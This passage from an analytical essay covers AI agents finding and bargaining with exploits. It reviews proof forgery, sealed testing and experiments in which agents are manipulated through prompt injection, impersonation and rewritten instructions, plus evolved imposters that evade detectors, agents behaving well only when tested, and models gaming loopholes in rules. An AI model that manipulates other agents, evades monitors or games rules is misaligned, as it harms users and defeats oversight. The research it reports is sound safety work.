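About two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) announced a proof of an impossible circuit that was better on every measure. The security firm had exploited two mistakes in the simulator. The simulator did not check that each operation had a valid code, and it carried out operations with invalid codes without counting them. It also accepted operations that used the same quantum bit as both input and output, which let the firm's circuit erase information in a way that a real quantum circuit can't. Google's unpatched verification code accepted the forged proof. Google then fixed the simulator, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

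The cryptography had worked correctly. It proved that the simulator had accepted the circuit, but the simulator should have rejected it. B can therefore bluff without an exploit against A's system if it has one against the program that checks the proof. A should inspect that program very carefully or write its own. Even then, the proof system may be faulty. In June 2026 the company Axiom reported a flaw in a different system, stwo-cairo, that let a dishonest prover forge proofs of false statements.

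### What A learns from a perfect proof

Google's secret lasted about two months. On 2 June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits that nearly matched Google's on quantum bits and used fewer of the costliest operations, called Toffoli gates. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, gives the figures:

| Circuit | Quantum bits | Toffoli gates |
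|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest bits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits, forged | 1,164 | 0 |
| Schrottenloher, fewest bits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, concluded, "We should just publish openly." In his view, the announcement drew attention to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists can remove the hardest part of finding it. People also learned from the announcement whom to pressure for the details.

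This case can't show how much the proof sped up the search. Google had already published the main technique in October 2025, and Schrottenloher was an expert who had been working on the same problem, so he might have succeeded without the proof. But the general point applies to any exploit, because a proof reveals at least that the exploit exists.

That alone can hurt B, because even a flawless zero-knowledge proof would prompt A to run the security check from the bargaining example, just as a careless hint would. B should therefore give the proof only after A has committed to a settlement. Zero-knowledge proofs reduce the need for conditional disclosure but don't remove it.

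### Trusted third parties

B could instead show its exploit to someone both sides trust, who tests it and tells A only the result. Six outside security firms do this kind of testing for Anthropic by trying to reproduce the flaws its models find. By November 2026 they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%, according to Anthropic. This gives the public some reason to trust the unopened hashes without seeing the flaws. There is less reason to trust the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent directly to projects without this check.

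These firms work for Anthropic and help get flaws repaired, which is easier than judging between enemies. A third party also learns the entire exploit, and may leak it, sell it or have it stolen. Two companies might accept that risk, but rival governments would struggle to find anyone they both trusted with a working exploit. Speed is another problem, because human review is the slowest part of the process and Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November.

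### Tests on a sealed copy

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only what the agents' devices had agreed to disclose and do. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

The same idea could work for an exploit. A would put a frozen copy of its Go program on a sealed computer, and B would add its attacking program. The computer would report who won each game and then erase everything. If B won all 20 games, A could be confident that B's advantage was real, since an attacker with a 70% win rate would win all 20 less than once in a thousand tries. A sealed test has an advantage over the other methods because it measures the chance of winning, which the two sides need to agree on. A zero-knowledge proof shows only that an exploit works on a given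 program.

Both sides have to trust the computer. If A built it, it might secretly record the games, and if B built it, it might report false results. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention secure multi-party computation as a possible aid. This technique lets two parties calculate a result together without either seeing the other's data.

A could also cheat by supplying a hardened copy that it doesn't use, so B's exploit appears to fail. If the copy is an AI agent that reveals its commitments, the real agent may follow different instructions. A published hash would help inspectors confirm that a deployed system matches the tested one, but they would first have to find every deployed system. An agent may also behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. DiGiovanni and Clifton deal with this in their own design by hiding from each program how many layers of simulation it is in, so it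 can't tell a simulation from the real decision.

### Exploits against trained models

The zero-knowledge proofs described above all concern ordinary software or quantum circuits. A similar proof for a Go program would show that the prover knows a series of moves that beats a particular network at particular settings. That claim is easy to state because the rules of Go define a win exactly. KataGo is public, so both sides could use the same copy.

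The amount of computation is a serious obstacle. If KataGo makes 150 moves at 4,096 visits each, it may run its network about 600,000 times, and each run takes a huge number of multiplications. Cuéllar and colleagues needed 37 hours for 1.3 million simple instructions. Their tool also doesn't directly support floating-point arithmetic, which computers usually use for fractions, and has to imitate it with many simpler steps. A proof system designed for neural networks should do better. The prover could also reduce the work by attacking KataGo at one visit per move, but that would prove much less.

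A jailbreak is harder to prove because no exact rule defines a harmful answer. The proof would probably have to include a second model to judge the answer, and the prover might find an input that fools that model, much as Trail of Bits fooled the simulator. If the target is a hosted chatbot, the prover doesn't have the model's weights and couldn't construct the proof without the company's help.

Having a third party confirm that an exploit works is more practical for now. Readers who trust the UK AI Security Institute, for example, can believe its reports of universal jailbreaks without seeing the prompts. A company could also let a jailbreaker use a sealed copy of its model, if a judge inside the sealed system checked the answers and released only a score.

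### Keeping A bound and the proof current

Whichever method B uses, it needs a way to make A keep its side of the bargain. This is fairly simple for a payment, because A could deposit the money in a smart contract that releases it when B supplies a valid proof. But a smart contract can't hold a disputed territory, and a government that promises not to search for the flaw can easily search in secret.

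A proof also applies only to the version of the system that B attacked. In the bargaining example, A makes the higher offer only if it is more than 71% sure that the exploit exists. If exploits of this kind last 6.9 years on average and are equally likely to fail at any time, A's confidence would drop below 71% about 2.3 years after the proof. With an average life of one year, that would happen after about four months, or sooner if the proof prompted A to search harder. B could prove the exploit again after each update only if it could get a copy of the new version, which A has good reason not to provide.

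## What happens when AI agents probe one another

People, or programs they trained against a fixed target, found most of the exploits described so far. An AI agent (a language model that can take actions such as sending email, running code or paying for things) could search for exploits itself, and its target may be another agent that can also learn. Experiments have begun to show how agents manipulate one another and how attackers and defenders change over many rounds. None of the experiments below gave an agent a secret exploit and let it choose whether to use it, save it or bargain with it.

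### What spread between agents in a laboratory

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). Each agent had its own virtual computer, a lasting memory, an email account and access to a chat server that it shared with people and other agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The attackers were people, so the study mainly shows what can spread from one agent to another after a person has manipulated the first.

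In the clearest case, a researcher persuaded an agent, Ash, to help write rules for the chat server and keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules, and later added instructions for Ash to follow on certain days. One was to try to make other agents shut down. Ash refused about half the time. The researcher then reworded the instructions, sometimes using Ash's reasons for refusing, and Ash eventually complied every time. It sent another agent manipulative emails and removed people from the server. It also shared the link with a third agent without being told to, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too.

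Other attempts failed. One agent refused to broadcast hidden instructions to other agents, however the researcher disguised them. In another case, one agent warned another. Doug and Mira, the two agents that ran on Claude, received the same suspicious request to move a file, which Doug refused and Mira carried out. When Doug read Mira's summary of the day in a shared channel, it warned Mira that the researcher was trying the same thing on both of them, and Mira replied that it would refuse such requests in future. No researcher had prompted this exchange. But Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have kept to it.

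Agents can therefore pass both attacks and warnings to one another. The study can't show how often either happens, because the researchers were looking for single examples of failure and gave the agents much freer access than the software's makers recommend. The agents also rarely planned or started anything on their own, even after Shapira and colleagues fixed faults in the agents' scheduling software, so the study provides little evidence about agents that set out to find exploits.

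### Manipulation in bargaining and trade

Agents had more reason to manipulate one another in a negotiation contest. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) asked 253 people to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then had every agent bargain with every other over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. The first version of the study covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version covers more than 180,000, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

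The entry that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection to get rival agents to reveal their bargaining positions. It then put pressure on them whenever they offered worse terms than it knew they would accept. Walsh points out that people would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate, whereas developers train language models to follow instructions. The exploit revealed the kind of private information that A could not get about B's strength in the bargaining example, though only to the side that used it.

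This entry did not win the contest. Its rivals rated it among the worst 4% of agents to deal with, and the organisers counted those ratings in the final scoring. The overall winner prepared a detailed plan before each negotiation and had safeguards to stop rivals from reading the plan. The winner reached a deal 81% of the time and still claimed more value than about 93% of the entries.

The result depended heavily on the scoring rules, so it doesn't show that manipulation is a losing strategy in general. In a single deal with a stranger, with no ratings, the manipulative agent would have come out ahead. Its rivals also couldn't adapt, because each negotiation was a separate encounter. Nobody tested the winner's safeguards without its planning, so they may have contributed little to its success.

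Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. In one experiment, a dishonest business used its description to invent awards or customer reviews, frighten buyers away from competitors, or attempt prompt injection. Shopping agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost unaffected. Those running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, though strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, prompt injection often led agents to send every payment to the dishonest business.

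All the models had another weakness, which sellers could exploit without deception. Buyers' agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never the third, so a seller could gain an advantage by replying faster, even with a worse product. The agents did not learn from past purchases, so the experiment shows which weaknesses they started with but not how long those weaknesses would have lasted. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

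Some advantages between agents come from greater capability rather than from an exploit. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more than when the two sides' agents were equally capable. Telling such a buyer that the seller has a better agent doesn't remove the disadvantage, because there is no single flaw to patch.

### Attackers and defenders that keep learning

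Researchers have to let both sides change to find out how long an advantage lasts. Developers commonly train an attacking model, train the defender on its attacks, and repeat, much as in the nine rounds of the Go experiment. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) instead trained both models at the same time, a method they call AdvGame.

Each round starts with a request that is either harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites it without changing its meaning, and the defender answers. Another model then compares pairs of answers and pairs of attacks, and both sides learn from its choices. The defender earns credit for helping with harmless requests and for steering harmful ones towards safe information. The attacker earns credit when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Paulus and colleagues chose not to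 reward the attacker for everything that hurt the defender, because the attacker could then have won by making the defender write gibberish.

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Each model is penalised for moving away from its original behaviour, so there is a single best way to answer each prompt. The defender can then choose its best answer to each prompt separately, without considering how often the attacker will use it. The attacker has a single best response to that defender.

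The proof assumes idealised players. A real neural network can't adjust its answer to one prompt without affecting its answers to others, and KataGo's repeated failures on new rings show how much that can matter. The proof also lets the defender's best answer depend on whether the original request was harmful, but a real defender has to guess this from the rewritten prompt. Training may therefore not reach the equilibrium that exists in theory, and even there the attacker may still succeed some of the time.

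The method made small versions of Llama and Qwen, two families of openly available models, harder to attack while keeping them about as useful as before, or more useful. It also produced an attacker, which whoever trains the defender can use to find weaknesses in other people's models.

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, studied deception inside a team. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro played chess as a team against a strong program. On each turn they discussed four possible moves and voted. In some games, one of the four was an imposter that argued for a weak move. The table gives the team's median position at the end of 20 games, in hundredths of a pawn. An agent playing alone scored 0.

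| Team | Final position |
|---|---|
| Four honest agents | +198 |
| Four honest agents, warned that one may be an imposter | +46.5 |
| One strong imposter, no warning | −284.5 |
| One strong imposter, others warned | +145 |
| One strong imposter, outside detector reports its suspicions to the team | +30.5 |
| One strong imposter, outside detector silently expels suspects | +262 |

The researchers had developed the strong imposter by automated search. They varied ten features of its instructions, such as its tone and the kind of false argument it used, and kept the combinations that did the most damage and best avoided detection. The search produced 240 strategies over four generations. A simple detector that looked at pairs of words had an F1 score of 0.99 on the first 178 strategies. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of imposters caught with the share of accusations that are correct.)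 On the last 62, which had evolved to avoid such detectors, its score fell to 0.02, so a detection method can evidently lose its value as completely as an exploit can.

Le Mercier and colleagues addressed this by training a small language model to adjust to a new strategy from 20 labelled examples, half from imposters and half from honest agents. The adjustment takes seconds. It improved detection of 43 of the 62 new strategies and raised the F1 score by 0.19 on average. But someone has to collect and label the examples first, and by then the imposter has taken at least ten turns.

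The experiment ended without evolving new imposters against the adjusted detector. The share of honest agents that an imposter persuaded levelled off at about a third after the second generation, while a combined measure of persuasion and damage was still rising in the fourth. We therefore can't tell whether the contest would have settled or continued for another round.

In a third, much longer project, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems, many based on real rules for things like drug patents, air fares and credit cards. A language model proposed plans, a simulator scored the results, and the model learned from the scores. Some of its plans followed the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers' system wrote a new rule against it for the next round.

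In five of these systems they continued for 100 rounds. The model found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each, and the total kept rising. Many patches had banned a plan's visible features but not its underlying mechanism. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, later plans used the same mechanism in wording that complied with the patches. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first loophole, but the model still found most of the historical ones.

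Liu and colleagues conclude that this process does not settle, but their figures also show some progress for the defence. In most of the five systems, the best score came early, so the patches had probably closed the most profitable loopholes first. In four of the five, no plan in the final round got past the accumulated patches. This is weak evidence of lasting safety, because each round of the main experiments contained only six plans, but it suggests that exploits can become less valuable even if the supply of them never ends.

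### What differs from human rivals

Searching for exploits with AI agents is cheap. Le Mercier and colleagues spent about $1,100 on the model that generated all their games and imposters. Automated search also makes it more likely that two rivals find the same exploit. In the study of rule systems, the main model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes that institutions had later closed, and four other models rediscovered 46% to 52%. If one model's finds were statistically independent of another's, a second model would find about half of the loopholes the first had found. The overlap would be larger if both tended to find the easy ones.

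This is far above the rate in the RAND study, where outsiders found 5.8% of secret software flaws in a typical year. The comparison is rough because the models may have read about these loopholes during training, which would be impossible with a true secret. Still, someone who finds an exploit with a widely available model should expect others to find it the same way.

An agent that probes another usually leaves a record, but the target can learn from it only if the record reaches the part of the system that makes the next decision. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed their display name to match that of the owner of an AI agent called Ash. Ash noticed the false identity in the channel where the two had already been talking. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no access to what it had noticed earlier. There, Ash accepted the false identity and deleted its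 own memory files on request.

The attacker also learns from failed probes, as the researcher did when Ash explained its refusals. Defenders, like holders of exploits, can therefore gain by hiding what they know. Le Mercier and colleagues give the attacker's learning as a reason to keep detection outside the group. An imposter that takes part in the discussion sees every accusation and the reasons for it, but it learns almost nothing from being silently expelled.

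An attacker with a copy of the target leaves no such record, as in the Go experiments. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, searched for weaknesses in a finished program that plays a football video game. The search slightly changed the starting situation, measured how much worse the program did than other players would, and kept the situations where the gap was largest. In the negotiation contest, every entrant could practise on the model that all their rivals would use, but couldn't see the rivals' instructions. This practice probably helped one entrant develop a manipulation that worked on agents they had never faced.

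Access to a private copy therefore matters more than speed alone. An attacker can learn from a copy without the defender learning anything, whereas probing the live system faster also gives the defender more to learn from.

### Flaws shared by agents built on one model

Agents built on the same model have had the same training, so a trick that works on one may work on all of them. In the chess experiment, the imposter persuaded none of the three honest agents on 69% of its turns, all three on 25%, and one or two on 6%. Some of this agreement came from the discussion, since the agents read one another's messages before voting, and the experiment had no team of mixed models for comparison. When Le Mercier and colleagues gave complete transcripts to Gemini, the same model the agents used, and asked it to identify the imposter, it failed on 61% of them.

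In another case, Doug and Mira both received an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected it. But they checked the story by sending a question to the account that had supposedly been stolen, and each treated the other's agreement as further support for rejecting the email. If the story had been true, both would have wrongly rejected it.

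However, agents that share a model can behave differently. Doug and Mira responded differently to the request to move a file, and the winner of the negotiation contest had safeguards that many rivals on the same model apparently lacked. An agent's instructions and memory can compensate for a flaw in its model. Different models can also share a flaw, such as the preference for the first offer.

The choice between using an exploit and saving it changes when the holder's own system has the same flaw. Suppose A and B run agents on one model, and B discovers a flaw that affects both. B would gain 1 by striking now and would lose 3 if A struck it the same way. If B waits and A doesn't strike first, B will get a better opportunity worth 2, after allowing for any retaliation. Let *r* be the chance that A copies B's attack and uses it before B has repaired its own agent. Let *c* be the chance that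 A finds the flaw independently and strikes first while B waits. Striking is worth 1 − 3*r* to B, and waiting is worth 2(1 − *c*) − 3*c*, or 2 − 5*c*. If B publishes the flaw and both sides repair it, B's payoff is 0.

| Chance that A finds the flaw and strikes first | Chance that A copies B's attack | Strike | Hold | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | −0.5 | **1.5** | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | **0.7** | −0.5 | 0 |
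| 50% | 50% | −0.5 | −0.5 | **0** |

Publishing is B's best choice when *r* is above a third and *c* is above two-fifths. B then expects to lose whether it strikes or waits, so it gains by publishing, which protects both A and itself. Easy automated search raises *c* and detailed logs raise *r*, so agents that share a model may have reason to publish more often than human rivals do. Both players disclose for the same reason in one of Bao and colleagues' examples.

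The result changes if B can protect its own agent secretly, because B then no longer risks the loss of 3 and does better to strike or wait. The contest winner's safeguards suggest that this is sometimes possible. It is harder when the flaw lies deep in a hosted model, because only the company that runs the model can change it. In that case, a private report to the company protects everyone who uses the model. Publishing a flaw in an openly available model protects owners who repair their copies quickly but exposes those who don't, including owners who had no part in the dispute.

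### Two readings of the evidence

These results support two different expectations about conflict between agents. In the more worrying one, agents will often hold short-lived exploits that their rivals don't know about. The threshold rule then favours using these exploits early, and the unaware rivals will offer too little in negotiations. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI may also make conflict cheaper and harder to detect. An attack that the victim doesn't notice has high stealth, which is another reason to use an exploit early.

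Two results support part of this view. A hidden manipulation won its user more value in the negotiation contest, and new exploits kept appearing after every patch in the long run of loopholes. Suspicion alone can also do harm. The warned chess team lost most of its advantage in games with no imposter, and some honest agents concluded that they must be the imposter. But the central steps remain theoretical. No agent in these experiments attacked early because its exploit was about to expire, or rejected a settlement because of an exploit it could not reveal.

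A more hopeful view is that agents will probe one another so often, and repair themselves so quickly, that no exploit gives much of an advantage for long. Some evidence supports this: the chess detector adjusted within seconds, the models that trained against a learning attacker became more robust, and the best loophole scores came early. If everyone also assumes that rivals can find exploits, a hidden one will surprise nobody. The Go experiments are the strongest evidence against the hopeful view, since attackers kept beating programs that had learned from many earlier attacks. However, those attackers could practise on copies of the programs, which they couldn't do with a rival's private agent.

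Nearly all the evidence on both sides comes from games and simulations. *Agents of Chaos* used working email accounts and computers, but its attackers were people and it ran for only two weeks. The loophole study used simulated institutions, and AI models judged the results. In the negotiation contest, real models bargained over invented goods, and no one could repair an agent between rounds.

An agent that manipulates a rival repeatedly will probably give itself away, while one that needs a single decisive success has a good chance of getting it before anyone reacts. The chess detector flagged strong imposters on only about a third of their turns when a different agent played the imposter each time. When the same agent was the imposter throughout, the detector expelled it in 89% of games, after seven decisions on average, and wrongly expelled only one honest agent in all 20 games. Quick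 repair therefore protects better in everyday trade than against an attack that could end the dispute at once.

Both expectations could also be right. In the bargaining example, A makes a low offer and risks a fight unless it puts the probability that B has an exploit above *d*/(*d* + *F*), where *d* is the exploit's effect on B's chance of winning and *F* is the total amount wasted by fighting. Suppose quick repair cuts *d* from 0.5 to 0.05. With *F* at 0.2, the cutoff drops from 71% to 20%, so even a modest suspicion prevents a fight. But if AI also cuts the waste from fighting to a tenth, *F* falls to 0.02 and the cutoff returns to 71%. A and B would then fight as often as before, but over much smaller advantages and with a tenth of the waste per fight.
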